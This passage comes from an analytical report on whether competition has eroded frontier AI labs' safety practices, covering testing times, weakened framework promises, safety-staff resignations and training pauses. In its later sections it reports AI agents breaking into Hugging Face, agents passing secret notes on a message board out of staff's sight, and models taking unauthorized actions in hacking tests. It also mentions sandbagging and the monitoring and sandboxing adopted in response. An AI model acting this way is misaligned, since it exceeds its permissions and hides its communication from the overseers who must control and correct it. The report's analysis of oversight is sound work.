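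Neither study shows a general collapse. Since the index's previous edition, in winter 2025, OpenAI has slipped from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, but Meta has risen from D to D+, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have kept their grades. If "stays careful" means more careful than other labs, the three labs that present themselves as responsible still score higher than xAI, though Google DeepMind's lead over it in SaferAI's study is small. Google DeepMind scored lower than xAI on governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, with 12 percent to xAI's 16.

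### Military work

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. All four now seek defense partnerships, as do xAI and the French company Mistral. xAI has committed to military work "without ideological constraints".

Anthropic kept more of its limits than that. It still refuses to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and it gave up a Pentagon contract over those limits. But the reviewers criticized it over a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. When journalists asked Amodei about one strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a person had made the final decision.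 So Anthropic's remaining limits still allow its models to contribute to lethal attacks.

The reversals show companies giving up a restriction on what they could sell. They don't show that the labs have become less careful about losing control of AI, and someone who thinks that democracies need AI for their defense could welcome them. The companies with bans moved toward the position of those without, as one would expect if competition mattered. Government pressure could also explain this, as it could Google's Pentagon deal.

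### Broader frameworks with weaker promises

The frameworks have also improved. OpenAI now studies whether models deliberately underperform in tests or undermine safeguards, and it treats self-improving AI as a separate danger. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and the risks of using models inside the company. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with describing in more detail how disasters could happen and with adding provisions on loss of control. Many more companies have frameworks than in 2023, although Stelling and colleagues count six that promised one at a 2024 summit in Seoul and had not published it.

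Some of this progress came from labs copying each other, as one would expect in a race to the top. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on models' abilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped it decide which dangers to track. But labs also seem to have copied each other's competitor clauses. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024. In February 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks that compared their models with what was already available, some more explicitly than others. OpenAI added its clause that April.

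Most of the promises that could make a company pause have become weaker, though not every part of the policies has. A pause would delay a lab's models and reduce its sales, while adding a new danger to its framework need not delay any model. Commercial pressure is easiest to see in these weakened promises, because a competitor clause makes a lab's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. There is less evidence that commercial pressure led Google DeepMind and xAI to make their wording vaguer, and neither company explained the change.

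The labs could have promised more by copying from each other's frameworks. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice for each criterion from among the 12 frameworks would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices would score 75 percent and the median company scored 20 percent. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so the novelty of AI does not easily explain why most AI companies lack them.

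## Have faster releases cut into safety testing?

A lab can cut safety testing short to meet a launch date without changing its safety framework. People who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o say this happened in May 2024, and testers described something similar in spring 2025. In 2026 the labs mostly published their safety reports on time, but outside testers had weeks with a new model, compared with about six months of testing for GPT-4.

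### Release dates and testing times

Each gap in the table runs from the earlier model named beside it. Other releases often came in between.

| Model | Released | Gap | Safety report on launch day | Time testers had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | – | Yes | About 6 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 4, 2024 | 8 months after Claude 2 | Yes | Not known |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 14 months after GPT-4 | No, 3 months later | 7–9 days |
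| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | 3 months after Gemini 2.0 Flash | No, 22 days later | Not known |
| OpenAI o3 | April 16, 2025 | 7 months after o1-preview | Yes | Days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3 months after Gemini 3 Pro | Short report, relying on an earlier one | 2–3 weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 7 weeks after GPT-5.4 | Yes | 2–3 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 4 months after Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Not known |
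| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | 12 weeks after Fable 5 | Yes | Not known |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 4 months after GPT-5.5 | Yes | Not known |

The testing times are not strictly comparable, because the figures for 2023 to 2025 include the lab's own tests, while those for 2026 show the longest time any one outside group had access.

New model generations arrive faster than they used to. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Smaller releases can be weeks apart. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list GPT-5.4 four weeks after the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Short gaps leave less room to delay a release if a test finds something worrying. They don't prove that a lab tests less, though, because different teams can prepare several models at once.

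### GPT-4o and o1 in 2024

The clearest evidence that deadlines have limited safety testing still comes from cases in 2024. GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT, was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week, and OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing had begun.

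In *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) put the testing time at nine days, with some people working more than 20 hours a day. Safety staff pleaded with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date could not move. OpenAI had picked May 13 to draw attention away from the announcements at Google's developer conference, which began the next day.

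By this account, the testing was not quite finished at launch. Afterwards, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to reach "high" risk on persuasion, a level at which OpenAI had promised not to release a model. OpenAI replied that the later tests were flawed, that its "medium" rating was correct, and that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. Outsiders can't tell who was right, but with a few more weeks OpenAI could have settled the question before release.

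A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Post that the week was long enough to complete the tests, and that the company's leaders had agreed to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the results were alarming. This fallback was a real safeguard, but the same person called the timing "squeezed" and recalled the team saying afterwards, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

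Four months later, OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. Kahn and colleagues report that Altman pushed to launch it almost as soon as it was trained, largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Managers overruled staff who thought it wasn't ready, and the team that makes models safer and more helpful was still refining it after the launch. Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a fellow member of the board's safety committee, said the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluations. The commercial motive is better documented for GPT-4o than for o1, because several sources cited the Google event, while the claim about investors comes from one anonymous source.

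### Days instead of months

In April 2025, nine months after OpenAI had promised more time for testing, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting only days with the company's newest models. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), the newspaper spoke to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested models for it, and reported that some of GPT-4's worrying abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. A test lasting a few days would probably have missed them.

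The sources blamed competition. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of, and Windows Central quotes a tester who thought growing demand was the reason "they want it out faster". The sources were close to the work, but they were anonymous and may not have known how managers set the dates. No document or named executive has confirmed the motive.

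The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, complained on the record about limited testing time. In its evaluation of o3, quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple tools to help it act. METR expected that more effort would bring out higher scores. A safety decision needs an estimate close to the most o3 could do, but these results only showed a minimum.

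The Financial Times also found gaps in what OpenAI tested. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, weaker models to see whether they could help with biological weapons. Some tests also used checkpoints, which are unfinished versions that OpenAI kept training. A former technical employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

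### Missing and late reports

Labs usually publish a safety report (often called a system card or model card) when they release a major model. On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. A spokesperson explained that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (AllSides, 2025). When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in May, it said that GPT-4.1 had gone through standard safety evaluations and posted the results on a new website. OpenAI had therefore tested the model, but customers used it for a month before they could see the results.

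Google's delay is harder to excuse. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a safety report, and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, quotes Google's explanation that the release was "experimental". But anyone could use the model for free. On April 16, Google published a six-page report, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, called "meager" in Fortune. A longer report followed in late June.

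In 2023 Google and OpenAI both promised the White House that they would report publicly on the safety of new models. The original promise covered models more powerful overall than any then available. OpenAI could plausibly say that GPT-4.1 fell outside it. That argument was weaker for Google, which had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as better than its rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. Google called the claim that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

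Neither case includes evidence that a rival's launch or a commercial deadline caused the delay. Competition may have made both companies reluctant to hold back a finished model until its report was ready, but they could also have been disorganized or thought the reports unimportant. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Miranda Bogen, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who objected that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models.

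### The White House commitments

The reporting promise was one of eight that 15 AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to look for weaknesses. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team discussed the remaining cases. The team counted only evidence that the companies had published themselves by the end of 2024.

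The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The study gives the average for this promise as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 in another, but only 17 fits the individual scores it reports.) The next weakest area, at 34 percent, was rewarding outsiders who find flaws.

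A zero can reflect secrecy or neglect, especially on security, where publishing too much helps thieves. A high score doesn't show that a company tested carefully either. OpenAI could score 83 percent for the year in which it rushed GPT-4o because the questions were about whether companies test and report, not how long they take. OpenAI did lose the point for empowering its trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection earned it, by making safety checks part of their launch preparations.

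The results suggest that the three labs were more open than most of the industry, which supports their defenders if "stays careful" means careful compared with other companies. The results also fit the idea that companies keep the promises their customers notice. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.

### Testing in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing long reports with their flagship models, and missing reports were no longer the main problem. Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1 ran to more than 200 pages, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. There were still gaps. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.4 did not cover the more powerful Pro version.

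Testing times recovered only partly. In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that the longest any outside group had to test GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was two to three weeks. Anthropic gave no figure for Claude Opus 4.7. Some of the shortage of testing came from the testers themselves. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, partly because it lacked the staff and partly because it was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

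Outside testers did get closer access to GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave them a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and let those who needed it read the model's reasoning. They received earlier checkpoints and the final candidate for release, which partly addresses the complaint from 2025. But they finished after OpenAI had made the model widely available to its own staff, so they could not warn of dangers from internal use before it began. For Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that could block a model before internal use.

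Human uplift trials, a slow kind of test, had largely disappeared. In these trials, researchers give people a task, such as one related to making a biological weapon, and compare those who have the model's help with those who don't. Anthropic ran them for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and the institute found none in the reports on GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A lab can reasonably rely on a recent trial if the new model is only slightly better, but after several such releases the old result is weak evidence about the current model.

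*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) recounts that Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on September 1, within hours of OpenAI's announcement about Astra's hacking abilities, and that OpenAI released Astra two days later. No public evidence shows that either company chose its date because of the other, though the timing looks like a race. OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release to add safeguards. Governments also affect release timing. The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* reported one such request, which was based on security concerns.

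### Efficient testing or less testing

OpenAI responds to criticism that it rushes safety testing by saying that automated tests do more in less time. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The argument has some force, since a program can put thousands of dangerous questions to a model overnight, and OpenAI's framework explicitly allows automated testing. But automated tests mostly find the problems they were designed to detect, and the abilities that surfaced two months into GPT-4's testing were unexpected.

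Labs also say that a small update needs less testing than a new model. Google DeepMind treated Gemini 3.1 Pro as an update to Gemini 3 Pro and referred readers to the earlier model's report for details. But small updates can go wrong. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, and four days later it withdrew the change because the model had become too eager to agree with users. That June, it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, within a week, after automated monitoring detected an increase in suspect content. The monitoring caught the problem only after customers had started using the update.

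Customers may not treat an update as minor either. Jurinčić, whose security company SplxAI tested GPT-4.1, told CyberScoop that he expected many businesses to switch to it from OpenAI's most popular model for business use.

A short test may be efficient or incomplete, and its length alone doesn't show which. A lab could find out by running its automated tests on an old model that experts had already spent months testing. Suppose the experts had found 20 dangerous behaviors. If the automated tests find 19 of them in three days, the lab has saved time and missed little, but if they find 8, it has cut its testing. The lab could also publish how its results changed as testers spent more time. Scores that have stopped rising suggest that more time would add little, whereas METR expected o3's scores to keep rising.

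Outsiders could learn a good deal by counting the serious abilities and weaknesses that people discover in the first few months after a launch but the lab's report missed. They would also need to know whether the tests were finished by launch day, whether they covered the version that went on sale, and what happened when testers asked for more time. An independent reviewer with access to the lab's records could check all of this. The Future of Life Institute looked for such a review of safety evaluations at the nine companies it graded and found none.

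## What do the departures of safety staff show?

Much of what the public knows about safety work inside the labs comes from people who quit. Some pointed to a specific promise their employer had not kept. Others described pressure in general terms or feared what the company might do later, so their resignations are weaker evidence of erosion.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI that is smarter than people. The company aimed to solve the problem within four years and, as Fortune (2024) reported, pledged 20 percent of its existing computing resources to the work. The pledge was worth a great deal because, as Lawfare pointed out, computing power is OpenAI's main expense.

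OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month, within days of the GPT-4o launch. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, left without criticizing the company. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities until they "reached a breaking point", according to Fortune (2024). He also wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute".

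In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. This figure and the promised 20 percent may be shares of different totals, so the team did not necessarily receive a tenth or less of what it was promised. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and planned to give the team the promised 20 evenly over four years, or 5 units a year. If the whole company was using 250 units a year by 2024, the team's 5 units would be 2 percent of the total, and OpenAI would have been on schedule.

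So the New Yorker's figure does not settle the matter, though OpenAI could settle it by publishing what the team used. Leike's testimony is harder to dismiss, since he ran the team and said it could not get what it needed. OpenAI also closed the team with more than three years of its plan left. If Leike is right about the reason, this is a clear case of erosion, in which a lab took resources from safety research to release products.

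### What people who left could say

The same month, Vox reported (in an article that Longterm Wiki has copied) that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some people were worth millions of dollars. Altman apologized, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and promised to fix the terms.

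A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter asking AI companies not to enforce agreements of this kind. The Hill reported their complaint that confidentiality agreements let them raise a problem only with the company that might be neglecting it. So the silence of former OpenAI employees before May 2024 was not evidence that they were satisfied.

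### The safety teams that followed

OpenAI has since closed or reorganized several other safety teams.

| Team | What happened | Its leader |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Dissolved, May 2024 | Leike joined Anthropic |
| AGI Readiness | Dissolved, October 2024 | Miles Brundage left to work outside the labs |
| Mission Alignment | Disbanded, February 2026, after 16 months | Joshua Achiam became "chief futurist", then left |
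| Preparedness | Split up by subject, July 2026; OpenAI denies disbanding it | Dylan Scandinaro stayed and now studies self-improving AI |

Brundage wrote that he thought he could be "more effective externally". His colleague Rosie Campbell then left, citing his departure and the closing of the team, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. One resignation can therefore lead to another without a change in company policy between them.

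The case of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks, shows how little the closing of a team can prove. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut the team down, but OpenAI told The Next Web that it had "not disbanded" the team and that leaders for each kind of risk now report to its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). In both accounts, the work continues. The new arrangement may help, since it puts the people who assess biological or hacking risks next to the engineers who build the models, but it may also leave nobody with a view of all the risks together. OpenAI could still warn of a serious risk, since it declared its first possible Critical model about a week later.

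In the same reorganization, OpenAI merged safety with research. In a memo quoted in aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that "release cycles have come down greatly" and that this had increased the demands on safety. Chen had no obvious reason to exaggerate this. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left that summer. He had defended OpenAI's faster testing in 2025. Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

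### The resignations of 2026

Anthropic had seen few public resignations of this kind before February 9, 2026, when Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, left. In a letter to colleagues, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to "truly let our values govern our actions" and that the organization constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not identify any decision he objected to. Fifteen days later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but no public evidence connects the two events. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week as Sharma over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT.

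Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 drew far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the main stage of building a model, so he was not on the safety staff. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Neither company gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) an immediate comment.

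Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (*Scoop*, 2026). He had been at the company for four months, and the theory of racing already predicts the same erosion. His claim that Anthropic's staff justify the race by their distrust of other labs is more useful, because he could observe it directly. He described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

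David Robinson was closer to the safety decisions. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an Atlantic essay on October 3, he wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken". He argued that the company finds problems by releasing models and then fixes them, which guarantees periodic failures that grow as the models become more capable. He wanted labs to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, but in three and a half years he had never met a colleague who had experience running either safely.

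Robinson considered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes, and wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". His account supports the reports that fast releases leave less time for safety work, and he is a named source whose job was to document that work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI did both that summer, but Pusateri's reply does not address Robinson's complaint about who works there and how little time they have.

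### How much a resignation proves

A resignation is most informative when the person leaving had inside knowledge and describes it precisely enough for others to check. Leike's complaint about computing power and Turner's about Google's Pentagon deal meet that standard, but Sharma's letter, however sincere, does not.

News coverage can make ordinary turnover look like an exodus. If a lab has 50 safety researchers and a fifth of them leave each year, as might happen at any technology company, journalists could report ten departures a year even though the lab replaced everyone who left. OpenAI has also lost many people who didn't work on safety. Business Insider counted 12 executives who left in roughly the first eight months of 2026, including the chief revenue officer.

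Labs seldom publish the size of their safety teams, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, estimated in August 2024 that its AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 people to about 16 (Fortune, 2024). If a fifth of the group left each year and nobody replaced them, it would lose six people in a year, so a loss of 14 suggests more than ordinary turnover. But the estimate comes from a critic, and the 14 may not have decided independently, since people often follow a manager who leaves. Kokotajlo suspected that many of them shared his view that OpenAI was not ready for AGI, though he could not speak for all of them.

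A list of resignations would miss even a large move of staff into security work. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026. These engineers can't, however, replace researchers who study how models go wrong.

Money affects both who leaves and what they say. An employee with millions of dollars in vested shares can afford either to resign on principle or to retire. Coxon gave up more than most by leaving Anthropic two months before any of his shares there vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does not make his forecast more accurate.

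People also move between labs. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. Someone who joins another frontier lab evidently does not think all frontier development should stop. If cautious researchers keep choosing the lab they consider safest, the race to the top is working as Amodei describes it. But the lab they leave has fewer people who will object to the next rushed launch. The effect on the safety of the whole industry depends on whether the careful lab would have been the one to build the most dangerous system.

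The silence of those who stay is just as hard to interpret, because they may be content, afraid or resigned to the race. After Coxon left, two senior Anthropic researchers showed that staff can agree with a departing colleague about the danger and keep working. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Neither man had resigned or had anything obvious to gain, so their statements are some of the best testimony that safety staff themselves feel the pressure.

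### Whether to leave

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, called on safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, acknowledged "real reasons" to stay, including access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it conflicts with their main goal of "making the next model easier to ship". He also rejected each company's claim that it must win the race because only it will behave morally. Bengio has an interest in these departures, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to hire safety-minded staff.

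His argument depends on what safety staff accomplish. If they mostly make models reliable enough to sell, their work may speed up the AI race, and leaving would slow it. If they find dangerous behavior and persuade managers to delay a release, their absence could do harm. Most staff probably do some of both. At OpenAI in 2024, safety staff got some of the delays they wanted, but not all.

Leaving also warns the public, and Coxon's case seems to support Bengio's view. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, though Forlini (2026) objected that he had not told readers what to do about the danger. By September 12, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, along with Hassabis, had endorsed slower development, and legislators were pressing for action (Berkowitz, 2026). However, the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed people, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,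 had called for slowing down before Coxon resigned. Newport, who recalls similar warnings from a former OpenAI engineer in 2023, found the resignation less shocking than the replies from Hubinger and Marks, who were both still employees. Their replies suggest that staff can sometimes warn the public without giving up their influence.

Someone who resigns as a warning can also do so only once, whereas someone who stays can object to every launch. A group that threatens to leave together has much more power than people who resign one at a time, because the company could not easily replace them all. OpenAI's staff used that power to bring Altman back in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to quit, but no group of safety staff has publicly made a comparable threat over a dangerous model.

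The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in a comment quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks individual decisions can still add up because if one person or lab stops, it becomes easier for others to stop too. This is plausible among colleagues who know each other, as Campbell's departure after Brundage's suggests. It's less clear that a lab would slow down because its most worried researchers had left, rather than replace them.

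### Pressure from inside

In July 2026 a large number of employees instead signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The 1,171 signers wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list when it had 1,134 names. In that copy, 533 signers worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, and nearly a quarter were anonymous.

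The letter was only partly a protest. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, and both of their companies endorsed it within hours. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers asked for help in slowing everyone and did not demand that their own employers go first, so executives could agree without immediately giving anything up. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, went further and urged labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced soon afterwards, although both companies were also responding to incidents with their own models.

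Staff take a greater risk when they apply pressure that the company has not approved. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, reportedly for mishandling sensitive information. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three denied leaking to the press and wrote that they had worked with outside groups within the norms of the time. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it has not made public. The three also wrote that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and they asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. If staff have to guess what is allowed, the cautious ones may stop raising concerns but stay at the company, and a count of departures would not include them.

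## When have labs given up speed or money for safety?

In 2026, frontier labs held back models, refused a customer and stopped some training for safety. These cases are the best evidence against the view that commercial pressure erodes safety commitments. Amodei claims more broadly that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. Mowshowitz (2026) only partly agrees. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice.

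To judge each case, we can ask how much speed or money the lab gave up, whether rivals did the same, whether it acted before or after an incident, and whether the sacrifice lasted. If the lab gave up nothing, its safety measure may only be advertising. If rivals make the same sacrifice, the lab loses less ground, so we learn less about what it would do alone. Acting before an incident takes some foresight, while a company has to make repairs afterward anyway. A pause that ends quickly may leave the lab almost where it would have been without it.

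| Case | Cost | Rivals | Incident | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Sales outside a chosen group | OpenAI also gives some models to partners first | Before | New flagship on general sale in June |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon unrestricted use, 2026 | A contract and some other business | Google signed a deal | None involved | Yes |
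| OpenAI pauses some training, summer 2026 | Two weeks, plus permanent monitoring costs | Anthropic paused too | After | Training resumed, monitoring stayed |
| Anthropic pauses some training, summer 2026 | Several weeks of riskier training | OpenAI paused too | After | Mostly over by September 1 |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026 | At least six weeks, and over 100 technical staff | OpenAI proposed shared standards | No specific incident | Until January at the earliest |

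### A withheld model and a refused customer

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave selected organizations access instead of putting the model on general sale, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. This was within about two months of Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, so the company was evidently still willing to hold a model back without such a promise.

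Anthropic gave up revenue this way, but not necessarily speed, because a lab can keep using a model it doesn't sell. Anthropic also kept launching other models, including Claude Fable 5 that June. The practice seems to have spread. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing models to select partners first. That looks like a small race to the top, though OpenAI had its own reasons for caution once it had a model as good at hacking as Astra.

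The dispute with the Pentagon cost Anthropic more. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and lost a contract as a result. It also lost some business with other companies after the government responded by labeling it a supply chain risk, a term meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. Google signed a deal, so Anthropic could not count on its rivals to take similar losses, but it has kept both bans.

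This is the best case on all four questions, and it is evidence that a lab will sometimes keep a promise after it becomes expensive. It is less informative about superintelligence. Anthropic restricted how a customer could use its models, which doesn't slow the development of more dangerous ones. The pressure also came from a government, and a company that resists an official's demand may still give in when a rival launches a product. The limits were also narrow enough to allow most military work.

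### The training pauses of summer 2026

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each job before letting it resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

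Separately, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of hacking risks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing progress on one of its own models for this reason. A White House official said OpenAI had told the government about the delay voluntarily.

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

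Monitoring could cost far more over time. OpenAI now uses automated systems to monitor its most capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests, and it estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing power used to run those models. If those runs cost a hypothetical $1 billion a year, monitoring would add about $200 million.

OpenAI adopted this safeguard even though it is expensive, customers can hardly see it, and rivals are close behind. If the erosion account is right, competition should weaken a safeguard like this early. But OpenAI adopted it only after an embarrassing accident. Before the break-in, it had not monitored all training runs that used tools, and its agents had been leaving each other secret notes on a message board that staff didn't know about. OpenAI also hasn't had to keep paying for the monitoring through several years of close competition.

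Anthropic paused some testing and training after three incidents, disclosed in July, in which its models took unauthorized actions during hacking tests. According to Axios, it stopped outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks while it set up real-time monitoring and strengthened the isolated environments where they train.

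Product teams stopped developing new features, and each team that Anthropic reassigned to security work had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by September 1, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring first.

Both labs had had accidents and paused at about the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on the day it disclosed its pause. The pause may have delayed the model a little, but Anthropic still had something new to sell. Nolan describes the two labs as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers leave.

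That description fits OpenAI's pause better than Anthropic's, because Anthropic said nothing about its pause for weeks and couldn't have won customers with it during that time. Anthropic probably paused because it thought its training environments were unsafe and wanted to fix them. Any lab might do the same after its models had attacked real systems, just as an airline might ground planes after a crash.

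### Four leaders on September 12

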